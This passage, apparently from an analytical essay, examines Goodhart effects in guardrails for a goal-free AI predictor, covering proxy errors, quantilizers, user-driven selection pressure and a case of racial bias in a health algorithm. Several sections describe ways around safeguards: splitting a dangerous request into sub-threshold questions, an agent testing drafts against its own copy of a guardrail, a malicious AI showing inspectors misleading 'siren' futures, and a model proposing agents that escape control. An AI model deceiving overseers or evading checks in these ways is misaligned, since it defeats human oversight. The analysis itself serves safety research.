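| Plans compared | Chance that the winner is a loophole | Winner's average true value without loopholes | Winner's average true value with loopholes |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
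| 1 | 0.01% | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| 10 | 0.1% | 1.09 | 1.08 |
| 100 | 1.0% | 1.77 | 1.66 |
| 1,000 | 9.5% | 2.29 | 1.12 |
| 10,000 | 63% | 2.72 | −5.3 |

Comparing more plans helps the company up to about 200 plans and hurts it beyond that. *Take Goodhart Seriously* argues that nobody can locate such a turning point in advance, and the example makes this plausible. The turning point depends on how common and how bad the loopholes are, and a company that compared 100 plans at a time would probably run dozens of searches without meeting one. It would have to draw about 30,000 plans to have a 95 percent chance of seeing a loophole, and someone would still have to recognize it.

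### Errors with heavy tails

Loopholes are an extreme case of a score whose errors are usually small but occasionally huge. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) studies such errors in general. A distribution has a *heavy tail* if the probability of exceeding *x* shrinks more slowly than any exponential, meaning that e^(*tx*) · P(*X* > *x*) goes to infinity for every positive *t*. Otherwise the tail is light, as in a normal distribution.

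Suppose a plan scores 10, the sum of its true value *V* and an error *X*. If *V* and *X* are both standard normal, by far the most likely explanation is that each is about 5. But if the chance of an error above *x* is instead 1/*x*³, an error above 10 has a chance of 1 in 1,000, while a true value above 5 has a chance of only about 3 in 10 million. The high score then almost certainly comes from the error alone, and the plan's true value is probably ordinary.

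Kwa and colleagues proved two results about accepting only options that score above a threshold, as that threshold keeps rising. Both assume that *V* and *X* are independent and that *V* has a finite mean. If *X* has a well-behaved heavy tail and the tail of *V* is sufficiently lighter, the average true value of the accepted options approaches the average for all options. If instead the tail of *X* shrinks faster than any exponential and *V* has no upper bound, the average true value of the accepted options rises without limit.

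The proof for heavy tails depends on a very high score being weak evidence of a plan's true value. To score 1,000, a plan with a true value of 2 needs an error of 998, and a plan with a true value of −2 needs an error of 1,002. With a tail of 1/*x*³, an error above 998 is only about 1 percent more likely than one above 1,002, so the score hardly helps to tell the good plan from the bad one. With normal errors, it is more likely by a factor of more than 10<sup>1,700</sup>.

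Kwa and colleagues call the fall back to average "catastrophic Goodhart", a strong name for a result that is no worse on average than picking a plan at random. This holds as long as the errors are independent of the true value, because large errors are then no more common among harmful plans than among harmless ones. The company would still gain nothing from its search, and it might have relaxed other precautions because it trusted the score. The fear that search finds the *most* harmful plans is justified only if the errors depend on the harm.

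Heavy tails can also defeat a common precaution in training language models on human feedback. Developers often penalize the trained model for departing from the original model, as measured by the *KL divergence*, which measures how much one probability distribution differs from another. Suppose the original model rarely produces a certain output, and the scorer mistakenly gives that output a score of a million. A model trained to produce it once in every 100,000 answers would behave normally nearly all the time, but the flawed score would add 10 to its average. Kwa and colleagues proved that, with heavy-tailed errors, a model can reach an arbitrarily high average score in this way while its divergence from the original shrinks toward zero and its true performance is no better.

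Kwa and colleagues scored 30,000 random sequences of text and 16,000 sequences written by a language model to see whether real scorers have heavy tails. The scores mostly looked light-tailed, which suggests light-tailed errors but doesn't establish them, because the sample covered a tiny fraction of possible texts. Earlier experiments had nevertheless found that true quality fell under strong optimization, and Kwa and colleagues think the most likely explanation is that real errors are not independent of quality.

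Bounding a score does not bound the damage. A guardrail that compares probabilities has bounded errors, because a probability can't be wrong by more than 1, and Kwa and colleagues say that a bounded or light-tailed score can prevent catastrophic Goodhart. But they also give the example of a stock-trading agent whose designers cap its reward, which leaves it with no incentive to take huge losses into account. The loopholes in the table don't need enormous errors either, because they only have to score slightly better than every honest plan.

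### Errors that go together with harm

Kwa and colleagues found a counterexample showing that light-tailed errors are not enough to make selection safe. Suppose a score has normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of 2 for plans whose true value is within one standard deviation of average, and is exact for all other plans. The errors average zero at every level of true value. Even so, nearly all the very high scores go to ordinary plans with large positive errors, and the true value of the top-scoring plan never gets far above average, however strong the selection.

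*The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (Majka and El-Mhamdi, 2025) drops the assumption of independence and distinguishes four outcomes as the threshold rises. There is no Goodhart effect if the score stays informative and the true value rises to its maximum. In the *benign* case, the true value still rises to its maximum, but the correlation between score and value among the accepted options falls to zero. The law is *weak* if the true value stays below some level short of its maximum, and *strong* if it falls to its minimum.

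They first let *V* and *X* be normal with variances *a* and *b* and covariance *c*. Above a high threshold *m*, the average true value is then about

*m*(*a* + *c*)/(*a* + *b* + 2*c*).

If *a* is greater than *b*, plans differ more in true value than in error. This fraction is then positive whatever the covariance, and the outcome is benign. So a weakening correlation near the top of a ranking is not by itself a sign that selection has started to do harm.

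The condition on the variances matters. Suppose that *a* is 1, *b* is 4 and *c* is −1.5, so that the worse a plan is, the more the score tends to overstate its value. The fraction becomes −1/4, and the best-scoring of 1,000 plans has an average true value of about −1.15, compared with 2.29 in the independent case. The scores are normally distributed with a standard deviation of √2 in both cases, so nobody could tell the helpful proxy from the harmful one by the scores alone. But measuring the true value of a few hundred ordinary plans would show a correlation with the score of about −0.35 instead of 0.71, so ordinary testing can catch this kind of failure, unlike a rare loophole.

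Their other example has a heavy-tailed error that tends to be largest when the true value is close to its minimum of zero. This is an instance of the strong law, and the selected option ends up worse than a random pick, which the milder theorem ruled out. The company's definition might behave like this if the plans that save the most money, and so score best, do so by cutting the most protection for workers' lungs.

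Majka and El-Mhamdi point out that, at a given high threshold, a lighter tail makes the true value lower, whereas with independent errors a heavier tail is worse. The reason is that fewer options pass the same threshold when the tail is light, so the threshold applies more pressure. If one instead measures pressure by the share of options that pass, the heaviness of the tail makes almost no difference in their example. With either tail, the top 1 in 10,000 options have on average about 1/10,000 of the usual true value.

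*Take Goodhart Seriously* concludes from such results that the strong law is plausibly the default under strong optimization, because real errors are unlikely to meet the narrow conditions for a better outcome. The theorems don't establish this, because Majka and El-Mhamdi constructed their example to have a particular dependence between error and value, and how often real proxies have a similar one is an empirical question.

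### Definitions that leave something out

The results so far assume that someone picks from a fixed supply of options. An agent that acts on the world can also give up some of one good thing to get more of another. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) models this with a world described by *L* attributes. People want more of every attribute, but limited resources rule out some combinations. A robot is given a proxy that increases with some of the attributes but omits at least one, and it keeps changing the world until the proxy is as high as possible.

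If the world settles into a final state, every omitted attribute ends up at its lowest possible level. If one were above that level, the robot could give up a little of it, use the freed resources to improve something in the proxy, and score higher. This need not be a disaster, because the lowest possible level may be tolerable.

Their main theorem identifies when optimizing an incomplete proxy is disastrous. For any level of utility, the possible states with at least that utility must form a compact set, which here means roughly that changing the world far enough in any direction leads to a state that is either impossible or bad. If this holds, and at least one omitted attribute can fall low enough, optimizing the proxy eventually takes people's utility below any given level. If the requirement fails, there is some incomplete proxy that the robot can maximize without this happening.

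For instance, let *s* be the company's savings and *h* its workers' health, in units such that *s* + *h* can't exceed 10. Let people's utility be −e^(−*s*) − e^(−*h*), so more of either always helps, but by less and less. The company starts with *s* at 1 and *h* at 9, and asks an agent to maximize savings. As the agent trades health for savings, utility first rises from −0.37 to −0.01, when both are 5. It then falls to −1 when health reaches 0 and to about −148 when health reaches −5. How far utility falls depends on how low health can go, which is a fact about the world that the proxy doesn't include.

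The theorem implies that a partial list of harms protects much less against an optimizer than in ordinary use. Suppose *H* covers nine of ten equally common harms. If nobody selects the plans, a perfect guardrail stops about nine-tenths of the harm. If an agent optimizes without limit under the theorem's conditions, the tenth harm alone can make the final outcome arbitrarily bad, and covering the other nine may make no difference to that limit. But the theorem doesn't establish how much search this takes, and it assumes an agent that can trade any attribute for any other and never stops.

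Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also found ways to avoid the bad outcome. If the robot must leave unchanged every attribute that the proxy omits, any gain in the proxy is a gain for people, though nobody knows how to enforce this for attributes they haven't thought of. People can also guarantee improvement for a while by continually updating the proxy to cover whatever matters most at the moment, as long as the robot wastes no resources and doesn't change the world faster than they can respond. Without the assumption about waste, they can rule out a loss only by switching the robot off immediately.

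A proxy that looks nearly right can still fail. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) gives an example in which an agent receives a large reward *M* for reaching its final goal, but must then spend a very long time in a state with little or no reward. The proxy is correct except that it also gives a reward of *M*/20 for standing at a stepping stone on the way to the goal. An agent that maximizes its average proxy reward stays at the stepping stone forever and never reaches the goal.

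This result is consistent with the bound by Sienicki and Sienicki, under which an optimizer loses at most 2ε if the error on every option is at most ε. Although *M*/20 is small compared with the prize, it is large compared with the average reward per step, which the long wait lowers. Whether an error in a harm definition is slight therefore depends on how it compares with the differences between the options the optimizer is choosing among.

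### Limiting the search

If strong selection is the problem, one remedy is to select less strongly. *New paper* (2015), an announcement by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), describes the *quantilizer*, proposed by MIRI researcher Jessica Taylor. A quantilizer starts from a base distribution of actions, such as what people would ordinarily do, ranks the actions by score, and picks at random from the top fraction *q*. With *q* at 0.01, it picks from the top 1 percent.

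Taylor proved that if costs are never negative, a quantilizer's expected cost is at most 1/*q* times the expected cost of sampling an action from the base distribution. Restricting the choice to a fraction *q* of the distribution makes any given action at most 1/*q* times as likely as before, so the expected cost can grow by at most the same factor.

In the opening example, a quantilizer with *q* at 0.1 adopts a loophole with a probability of 0.1 percent, and one with *q* at 0.01 does so with a probability of 1 percent. A quantilizer adopts a loophole every time only when *q* falls to 1 in 10,000. Picking the best of *N* options has a similar guarantee. Its expected cost is at most *N* times that of a single option, because the winner's cost can't exceed the total cost of all *N*. But quantilizers get more value for the same risk. In the model with normal errors and no loopholes, picking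 from the top 10 percent gives an average true value of 1.24, compared with 1.09 for the best of 10. Taylor also proved that no other strategy whose cost is limited in this way does better than a quantilizer.

The bound gives the claim about goal-free predictors some mathematical support. Suppose a guardrail passes 98 percent of the plans that reach it, and the company carries out whatever passes. This amounts to a quantilizer with *q* at 0.98, so the average harm per adopted plan is at most 1/0.98, or about 1.02, times what it would be without the guardrail. The bound holds for any harm, including those that *H* omits, however badly the designers chose *H*. A filter that blocks few plans may be useless, but its selection can't raise the average harm much. With a guardrail that blocks 100 answers in 1,000, the factor is 1/0.9, which matches the rise from 2 to 2.2 percent in the earlier example.

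However, the bound limits harm only relative to the base distribution. If the plans come from an agent that has searched for ones that pass, the base distribution already contains many plans that exploit loopholes, and 1.02 times its harm can still be large.

*How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?* (Carey, 2019) states the assumptions more exactly. It splits the true value of an action into the action's score and a hidden part that the score misses, and assumes that the hidden part lowers the true value by at most *k* on average under the base distribution. If the hidden part is never positive, a quantilizer's expected true value is at least its expected score minus *k*/*q*. If the hidden part can be good or bad without limit, this guarantee fails, and only imitating the base distribution is safe. For example, some low-scoring plans might include health checks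 that prevent many injuries, and a quantilizer would discard them with the other low-scoring plans.

In experiments on three simple games with deliberately flawed scores, Carey found that quantilizers did better than agents trained to maximize the score. They clearly beat plain imitation in only one game and did somewhat worse than it in the other two. Only one game met the conditions for Taylor's guarantee, and it was one of those two. A guarantee against large losses is compatible with modest results, and the quantilizers were only approximations learned from a limited number of demonstrations.

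MIRI mentions that ordinary quantilizers also do badly in repeated games. One reason is that the 1/*q* factors multiply across choices. If some harm requires ten bad choices in a row, each with a 1 in 100 chance in ordinary behavior, the harm almost never happens by accident. A quantilizer with *q* at 0.01 that makes each choice separately could make all ten certain without violating the bound on any of them. The same problem can arise in a long conversation when a guardrail checks one reply at a time.

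### What the models take as given

In all these models, the mathematician assigns every option a true value. Kovarik, van Merwijk and Mattsson (2024), in *Extinction Risks from AI*, ask what a model would need to be informative about the idea that almost any goal, pursued to the extreme, leads to human extinction. They take no position on whether the idea is true. One of their conditions is that concepts such as harm can't be basic ingredients of the model. A model in which an agent chooses between two actions labeled "help" and "harm" leaves out the difficulty of saying which is which.

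They also require that the agent be able to change or dismantle nearly anything in its environment, and that the environment offer at least one realistic way around restrictions, such as acting through other people or using effects that the designers didn't foresee. The theorems about tails include none of this, and the theorem about omitted attributes includes only a little. A model that met every condition might be too complicated to prove much about, which Kovarik and colleagues regard as a serious obstacle to settling the question by theory.

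Their standard is meant for unlimited optimization and is stricter than the company needs. For someone choosing among 1,000 plans, the simple models may be good enough, provided they use the right numbers for how often loopholes occur, how much harm each does, and how harm relates to score among the highest-scoring plans. No theorem gives these numbers for "any death within a year" or for any other real definition. Estimating them would require following up the plans that scored best and looking for injuries that the definition doesn't count. The mathematics also can't determine *N*, the number of drafts that compete for each approval, because that depends on the people and agents who bring their plans to the predictor.

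## Arguments that users and question choice bring the pressure back

People can create optimization pressure even when the predictor has no goal. A company, for example, can make more plans compete for each approval by submitting more of them, without changing the predictor. Critics of the view that misspecified values are less dangerous without an optimizer expect this to be normal, since people consult a predictor in order to choose something. They can choose among its answers or among the questions they ask it. The people it judges can also change their behavior to suit it, and a patient user can collect many acceptable answers that add up to something unacceptable.

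### Choosing among answers

In their 2025 paper, Bengio and colleagues contrasted a chess-playing AI, which prefers winning to losing, with a classifier that only fits its data and prefers nothing. A reader of the paper's online summary objected that anyone could train an AI to classify chess moves by quality, and that it would become a player as soon as someone treated its outputs as moves. This takes one extra line of code that plays the highest-rated move. In a game of 40 turns with about 35 legal moves each, that line picks one sequence out of roughly 10<sup>62</sup>, although the classifier rates only single moves.

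Matt MacDermott, who co-wrote the paper, replied with arguments he described as his own rather than Bengio's. He took the objection to imply that an AI whose answers people act on is as much of an agent as any other, which he considers clearly false. He argued that a powerful agent is worrying because training has selected its outputs to bring about some result even against resistance. Its outputs therefore depend on what people intend to do with them, whereas a pure question-answerer's answers depend only on something like truth.

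The chess example supports him. If the programmer changes the extra line to play the lowest-rated move, the same ratings produce a player that loses on purpose. An AI that wanted to win would respond by giving its best moves the lowest ratings, but a classifier has no reason to. The goal is in the extra line, where a programmer can read and delete it.

Even so, errors in the ratings matter more once the line is added. Suppose the classifier overrates a blunder in one position out of 10,000. A commentator who reads out the ratings will occasionally mislead the audience, but the player will make the blunder every time the position comes up. An opponent who knows about the error can steer the game there.

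MacDermott grants that a scaffold which feeds results back to a question-answerer can easily produce dangerous agency, though he is much less worried about someone who only asks it for a plan. In 2025, Bengio and colleagues described how a bad actor could turn a predictor into an agent in the same way, by repeatedly asking it what to do next and telling it what followed from each action. When Rob Wiblin asked in an interview whether the design was more consistent with agency than people had appreciated, Bengio agreed and partly blamed his own presentations, which had focused on predictors without hidden goals.

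People can also choose among descriptions of the future. Suppose the manager asks the predictor to describe the factory in ten years under each plan, and adopts the plan with the most attractive description. AI safety researchers use the term *siren world* for a future that looks irresistible but hides something terrible. In the original thought experiment, a malicious AI must describe futures honestly but may choose which ones to show inspectors. Their questions and impressions are far simpler than a whole future, so the AI can put the misery where they won't look.

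The argument then extends to searches without an AI. If siren worlds are possible, any search through all possible futures will come across them. The top-ranked futures would be those best at seeming good, which are unlikely to be the best to live in, since people who are really happy don't spend all day demonstrating it to a possible observer. This would hold even if good futures were more common, as one might expect because hiding misery takes extra machinery. Adding more checks doesn't change this if the search continues until something passes them all.

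The remedy is to search less. Suppose that inspectors would accept one future in 1,000, and that one in a billion is a siren world that they would rank above everything else. If they examined a billion futures and picked the one they ranked highest, they would have a 63 percent chance of picking a siren world. If they made only 25 yes-or-no decisions, they would be choosing among about 33 million futures, and the chance would fall to about 3 percent. If they took the first acceptable future they found, the chance would be one in a million. These figures assume that nobody has designed the options to win approval, so they would not apply if one of the 25 decisions were whether to switch on an AI that seeks the inspectors' approval.

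After the manager has picked a winning plan, she can think of a new question, such as how many of the workers will need dialysis. An honest predictor will answer it truthfully, which a malicious AI would not. The question is a fair test because it had no influence on which plan won. If she rejects the plan and resumes the search with that question added, the next winner will have been selected partly for passing it. She would need to keep thinking of new questions, and to stop searching before she ran out.

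The forum writer Veedrac makes a related argument in the 2022 essay *Optimality is the tiger, and agents are its teeth*. It describes a language model that gives good answers but has no wants, no plans and no memory between queries. A user asks it for the best way to get a lot of paperclips by tomorrow, and it recommends buying them online. When the user asks for a better way, the model responds with a short program that would query the model for a list of ideas, query it again for code to carry out each idea, and run all the code.

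In Veedrac's story, nobody has trained the model to build agents. It proposes one because the user has asked for something more effective, and an agent is an effective way to get paperclips. The user reads the program and decides not to run it, but the essay also imagines that if the user did, the programs could rewrite and coordinate themselves until they escaped control. Forbidding the model to call itself doesn't help much, because it then suggests calling another model.

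In this example, the word "better" supplies the optimization pressure, and each repetition of the request adds more. The essay is a thought experiment and doesn't show how often this would happen. A critic of *Optimality is the tiger and agents are its teeth* rejects its apparent assumption that agency and optimization power are independent. If the two usually go together, a predictor with little agency would be less likely to produce such powerful answers.

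Scientist AI's predictor is harder to misuse in this way because it returns a probability, not a program. A percentage rounded to a whole number has 101 possible values, so a single answer carries less than 7 bits of information and leaves little room for anything dangerous. But the user can get 1,024 programs from another AI, ask the predictor how many paperclips each is likely to deliver, and keep the best. That choice amounts to 10 bits of selection, and the programs can be as elaborate as the other AI can make them.

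### Choosing among questions

The manager can also keep the plan and reword the question. Suppose each wording of a question about a dangerous plan has an independent 5 percent chance of getting a wrongly reassuring answer. If she tries 20 wordings, the chance that at least one gets such an answer is 1 − 0.95^20, or about 64 percent. She can then put that answer in the file and leave out the other 19.

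Trying more wordings raises the risk of a wrongly reassuring answer most when errors are independent across wordings. But the wordings all concern the same plan, so an error in how the predictor models the plan will probably make every answer wrong. Suppose this happens 4 percent of the time, and otherwise each wording fails independently about 1 percent of the time. A single question still has a 5 percent chance of a wrongly reassuring answer, but trying more wordings raises that chance much less than if all errors were independent.

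| Wordings tried | Independent errors | Mostly shared errors | Fully shared errors |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 5% | 5% | 5% |
| 5 | 23% | 9% | 5% |
| 20 | 64% | 22% | 5% |
| 100 | 99% | 66% | 5% |

Shared errors hinder a careful manager looking for the truth as well as one looking for reassurance. The careful manager would ask the question in 20 ways and believe the most alarming answer. The chance that all 20 answers are wrongly reassuring is negligible if the errors are independent, but 4 percent if they are mostly shared, which is hardly better than asking once.

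A well-trained predictor should give users little opportunity to get the probability they want by rewording a statement. An ideal predictor would always give the same probability to two statements with the same meaning, so rewording would achieve nothing. More training strengthens this defense, unlike most of the others in this debate.

It doesn't help when the questions differ in meaning. "Will anyone die within a year?" and "Will anyone fall ill within twenty years?" have different correct answers. If the manager tries 20 definitions of harm, and each has an independent 5 percent chance of missing what is wrong with the plan, she again has a 64 percent chance of getting at least one reassuring answer, this time without any mistake by the predictor. Without being dishonest, she might find the first few definitions too strict, adjust them in ways that each seem reasonable, and stop when the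 answer looks right to her.

The manager can also change the context. Each query to the predictor consists of a statement and the circumstances to take as given. Suppose the chance of lung damage is 1 in 10,000 if everyone wears a respirator but 1 in 100 in practice, because respirators are hot and people take them off. If her query assumes that everyone wears one, the predictor will correctly answer 1 in 10,000, and the error will be in her assumption.

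Evan Hubinger and colleagues described a subtler danger in their 2023 paper *Conditioning Predictive Models*. They considered models that predict what people would observe under given conditions, such as the text of a document. A user who wants a brilliant solution to a problem might ask such a model to predict a paper containing one. To do this well, the model has to work out who would have written the paper. If the paper is brilliant enough, the most likely author may be a powerful AI with its own aims, and an accurate prediction would then be whatever that AI would write.

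This effect can be strong. Suppose that people write 99 percent of papers on the subject and dangerous AI systems write 1 percent. If a human paper has a one in a million chance of containing the solution and an AI paper has a one in a thousand chance, then about 91 percent of the papers that contain it come from the dangerous systems. Asking for something more modest, which people could plausibly have produced, lowers this share. Hubinger and colleagues recommend roughly this, along with adding conditions that make AI authorship less likely. The user in their example may mean well but still cause harm by asking for too much.

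Scientist AI is less exposed to this problem than an ordinary language model because its training separates what is true from what somebody wrote. Its users would mostly ask whether a proposed solution works rather than what a paper about one would contain, but they would still need a source for the proposal.

### Adaptation by the people being judged

The people and firms whose plans go through a guardrail can learn what it approves. Moritz Hardt and colleagues modeled this situation in 2016 under the name *strategic classification*. A judge announces a rule, and each applicant then decides how to respond. If an applicant's true features are *x*, the applicant presents whichever features *x*′ maximize

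*f*(*x*′) − *c*(*x*, *x*′),

where *f* is what the resulting verdict is worth to the applicant and *c* is the cost of the change. The judge knows that this will happen, and wants the verdicts to match what the applicants deserved before they changed anything.

Suppose the company approves suppliers that score at least 60 on a safety questionnaire. Approval is worth $50,000 to a supplier, and each extra point costs $5,000 in cosmetic changes. Every supplier with a true score above 50 will then score at least 60. The company can correct for this by raising the pass mark to 70, which only suppliers with true scores above 60 will find worth reaching. The right suppliers now pass, but one with a true score of 61 has to spend $45,000 on cosmetic changes.

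This correction works because every supplier faces the same costs and the company knows them. If some suppliers can raise their scores at half the cost, a pass mark of 70 admits any of those with a true score above 50. No pass mark helps if a supplier can keep its score unchanged while moving the harm to something the questionnaire doesn't measure. Some suppliers also gain their ten points through real improvements, such as installing ventilation, as the company hoped.

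Unlike a fixed rule, a good predictor can learn that suppliers exaggerate when a contract depends on the answer, provided its training treats documents as claims rather than facts, as Scientist AI's would. It could then discount flattering questionnaires, especially from suppliers that can improve their scores cheaply. This protects the company against false appearances, but not against a harmful solvent that really does kill nobody within a year.

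*Performative prediction*, a framework that Juan Perdomo and colleagues introduced in 2020, covers a wider range of reactions. It leaves out the applicants' costs and assumes only that releasing a model with settings θ changes the data to some distribution *D*(θ). A model is *performatively stable* if it is the best fit to the data that its own release produces, so retraining on those data wouldn't change it. Perdomo and colleagues proved that repeated retraining leads to a stable model if the data react weakly enough to changes in the model and the measure of error used in training meets certain conditions.

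For example, suppose a company publishes a forecast of next year's injury rate, and the workers take more care when the forecast is worse. The actual rate is 10 percent minus half the forecast, so a forecast of 10 percent leads to a rate of 5 percent. If the company uses each year's rate as the next year's forecast, the rate then rises to 7.5 percent, and the forecast eventually settles at about 6.7 percent, where it comes true. If the workers reacted twice as strongly, so that the rate was 10 percent minus the whole forecast, the forecasts would alternate between 10 percent and zero forever, even though a forecast of 5 percent would have come true.

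Scientist AI would not have to go through this cycle. Its predictor estimates what would happen if each possible forecast were issued, and the scaffold looks for one that would come true, or come closest if none would. With the stronger reaction, it would find the 5 percent forecast immediately. Fornasiere and colleagues acknowledge that nobody yet knows how to ensure accurate answers to such hypothetical questions. The 2025 paper by Bengio and colleagues suggested instead making forecasts for an imagined world that the predictor doesn't influence. With the weaker reaction, that forecast would be 10 percent. It would turn out to be wrong, but it would reduce the injury rate to 5 percent, whereas the forecast that comes true leaves it at 6.7 percent, so the more accurate forecast is not always the safer one.

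A flawed definition of harm remains a problem even when the predictor foresees how people will react to it. Suppose the guardrail counts only deaths within a year, and suppliers respond by replacing fast poisons with slow ones. A predictor that anticipates this will correctly forecast fewer such deaths. The more the suppliers exploit the definition, the safer their products look, even though the forecasts remain accurate.

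### Harm from many acceptable answers

The guardrail checks each answer separately, and as Bengio and colleagues concede, this does not limit the combined effect of many answers.

Suppose that a user needs ten facts to bring about *H*, and has a 60 percent chance of finding each one without the predictor. The chance of finding all ten is about 0.6 percent. Each fact the predictor supplies multiplies this chance by 1/0.6, or about 1.67. If the threshold is 0.7 and the predictor makes no errors, the guardrail releases the first seven facts, because each raises the log-odds by between 0.51 and 0.62. It blocks the eighth, which would raise them by 0.71. By then the user's chance of success is about 22 percent, and the log-odds have risen by 3.8, more than five times the limit for a single answer.

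This happens because the guardrail includes the effect of earlier answers in the baseline risk. By the seventh request, the chance of *H* is already 13 percent even if the guardrail withholds the answer, and the rule only measures how much one more fact would raise it. The predictor's answers are honest at each step, and *H* covers exactly the harm in question, so the failure doesn't depend on a flaw in the definition.

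Bengio and colleagues suggest giving the whole series of answers a risk budget. With a total budget of 0.7, the guardrail would release the first fact and refuse the second. But a service that has to divide the same budget equally among 1,000 answers can allow each only 0.0007, so it must refuse any answer that raises the odds of *H* by even a tenth of a percent. Answers to many ordinary questions about chemistry or medicine would exceed that limit.

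They leave open whether the budget should reset with each conversation. If it does, the user can return the next day for another fact. If it doesn't, harmless users will eventually use up their budget, and a determined user can still divide the questions among several accounts. The guardrail needs information about which answers will be combined, and that depends on what people do after they leave.

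Even without an optimizer, a thousand people could each ask one innocent question and together cause a harm that none of them wanted. An optimizer makes the problem much worse because it can split a dangerous request into parts that each fall just below the threshold, whereas ordinary questions fall there only by accident.

### How well the replies hold up

One reply is that people search slowly. If one draft in 10,000 is a loophole, a manager who checks 20 drafts a day will need about 500 days on average to find one, while an AI agent that checks 100,000 a day will need less than three hours. A limit on submissions would slow the agent to the manager's pace, and could well be the cheapest protection available. The limit is weaker against a malicious user, who may open 500 accounts and already have a good idea of where to look.

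People also care about things other than the score. The manager knows the workers, will have to face their families, and may be liable if they fall ill. She would probably reject a plan without ventilation even if it passed every check. This is a strong reply for ordinary users, and it explains why the manager is less dangerous than the arithmetic alone suggests. A malicious user's values could instead increase the danger, because that user may want the harm. An AI agent might have learned in training to care about workers' lungs, but the company would then be relying on the agent's values, and the point of a guardrail is to avoid having to trust them.

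A related reply is that people notice absurd results. They may notice a loophole that looks strange, such as a factory with no ventilation, but they are unlikely to notice a solvent that looks like any other and damages the kidneys after five years. A search whose plans must pass human review will also tend to produce plans that look normal to the reviewer, which makes flaws harder to notice. A malicious user does not want to be stopped, and an AI agent may carry out its plan before anyone has read it.

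The last of the four replies is that operators can limit what people ask. It is the only one that doesn't rely on the user's own restraint or judgement. Fornasiere and colleagues propose that public users ask only factual questions and none about how agents behave, with another copy of the system acting as the filter. They are optimistic that these two limits may be enough.

These limits would largely remove the problem that Hubinger and colleagues describe, because a user could not ask what a brilliant AI would write or what an expert would do in the user's place. But "Will plan 137 kill anyone within a year?" is a factual question that mentions no agent, so the manager could still ask it about 200 plans and keep the best. Suppliers can also adapt to the guardrail without asking it anything, so these limits don't stop them.

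The ban on questions about agents rules out asking whether suppliers will reformulate their products to pass the test, which a cautious manager ought to ask. Also, a filter that is a second copy of the predictor it protects will probably share that predictor's errors.

An operator could limit selection by requiring the company to fix its question before anyone drafts a plan, or to show the safety staff every wording and every rejected draft. Bengio and colleagues already require every choice among candidate outputs inside the scaffold to follow explicit, audited criteria. This requirement doesn't cover a manager who asks 20 questions and keeps one answer, because she chooses outside the scaffold.

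Such limits work only while the operator controls the system. Someone who stole the predictor could run it without the scaffold, the filter or the logs. In 2025, Bengio and colleagues therefore called for security measures and legal restrictions as well as technical guardrails.

An AI agent may be able to get around limits on submissions without stealing anything. If it can submit only 20 drafts and one in 10,000 is a loophole, it has a 0.2 percent chance of hitting one at random. But an agent that has learned to predict the guardrail's verdicts can test 100,000 drafts against its own imitation of the guardrail and submit only the one that does best. The operator's log would show a single plan that passed on the first attempt, just like the plan from the engineer who had never seen the definition.

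## Cases where a wrong definition did harm and nobody exploited it

A flawed definition can do harm even if nobody tries to exploit it. In the best-measured example, American health systems used a commercial algorithm to pick patients for extra care. In *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (2019), Ziad Obermeyer and colleagues showed that it ranked many Black patients below healthier white patients. Nothing in the study suggests that patients, doctors or hospitals were trying to influence the scores.

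### A health score that predicted cost

The extra care came from programs that give people with complex illnesses dedicated nurses and more appointments. Places are expensive, so health systems try to offer them to the patients who would benefit most, and they assume these are the patients with the greatest needs. The algorithm used a patient's insurance claims from one year, excluding race, to predict the patient's total medical costs in the next, so cost served as a proxy for need. By industry estimates, health systems and insurers apply such tools to about 200 million people in the United States each year.

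Outsiders can rarely examine such products, but Obermeyer and colleagues had the algorithm's inputs, its predictions, the outcome it was built to predict, and the later health records of 6,079 Black and 43,539 white patients at a large academic hospital. A score in the top 3 percent put a patient forward for the program automatically. A score above the 55th percentile prompted the patient's doctor to consider the program.

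At the threshold for automatic selection, Black patients had an average of 4.8 active chronic illnesses, 26.3 percent more than the average of 3.8 for white patients with the same score. Laboratory tests and blood pressure readings also showed that, at any given score, Black patients had more severe diabetes, high blood pressure, kidney failure and anemia.

The algorithm was trained to predict cost, and it did that well. Black and white patients with the same score went on to have roughly the same costs. In the top 5 percent of scores, the averages were $35,541 for Black patients and $34,059 for white patients. But among people with the same number of chronic illnesses, Black patients cost about $1,800 less a year. Obermeyer and colleagues suggest that poverty, distrust and discrimination reduce the care that Black patients receive. An accurate forecast of cost was therefore bound to understate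 their illness. The company's predictor had the same problem when it correctly forecast that a solvent would kill nobody within a year. More training would have made the cost forecasts more accurate without closing the gap in illness between Black and white patients with the same score.

To see how much the gap affected selection, the researchers simulated replacing white patients just above the threshold with sicker Black patients below it, until the patients at the margin were equally ill. This raised the share of Black patients among those selected automatically from 17.7 to 46.5 percent. The simulation used patients' actual health, which no real predictor would know in advance, so a practical correction would probably achieve less.

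The researchers also tested a practical correction, changing the label (the outcome a model learns to predict). They trained three models the same way on the same patients, each with a different label. The table describes the 3 percent of patients each model ranked highest.

| Label | Share who are Black | Share of all costs | Share of all active chronic illnesses |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Total cost | 14.1% | 16.5% | 10.5% |
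| Avoidable cost (emergencies and hospital stays) | 21.0% | 14.2% | 13.0% |
| Active chronic illnesses | 26.7% | 12.1% | 14.8% |

The model trained on illness selected patients who accounted for somewhat less of the total cost and somewhat more of the total illness than those selected by the model trained on cost, but it nearly doubled the share of selected patients who were Black. A hospital that compared the models only on overall accuracy might have thought the choice between them unimportant.

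The algorithm's manufacturer then repeated the analysis on about 3.7 million patients across the country. Black patients in that group had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than white patients with the same scores. When the researchers and the manufacturer replaced the label with an index combining predicted health and predicted cost, the excess fell to 7,758, a reduction of 84 percent. They left the rest of the model alone. (A count of diagnosed illnesses is also a proxy, since people who see doctors less often will get fewer diagnoses.)

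Doctors had a say in who joined the program, so they could have corrected the scores, but they did little to correct them. Black patients made up 19.2 percent of those enrolled. Picking at random among patients with similar scores would have given 18.3 percent, and picking those with the worst predicted health at each score would have given 26.9 percent. This weakens the argument that people will notice a faulty score, at least when the mistake shows only if someone compares thousands of patients.

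The flawed score may still have been better than none. Black patients were 11.9 percent of the sample and 17.7 percent of those selected automatically, so a lottery would have given them fewer places. The harm was that some care went to healthier people when a better definition would have directed it to sicker ones.

### An averaged income that created debts

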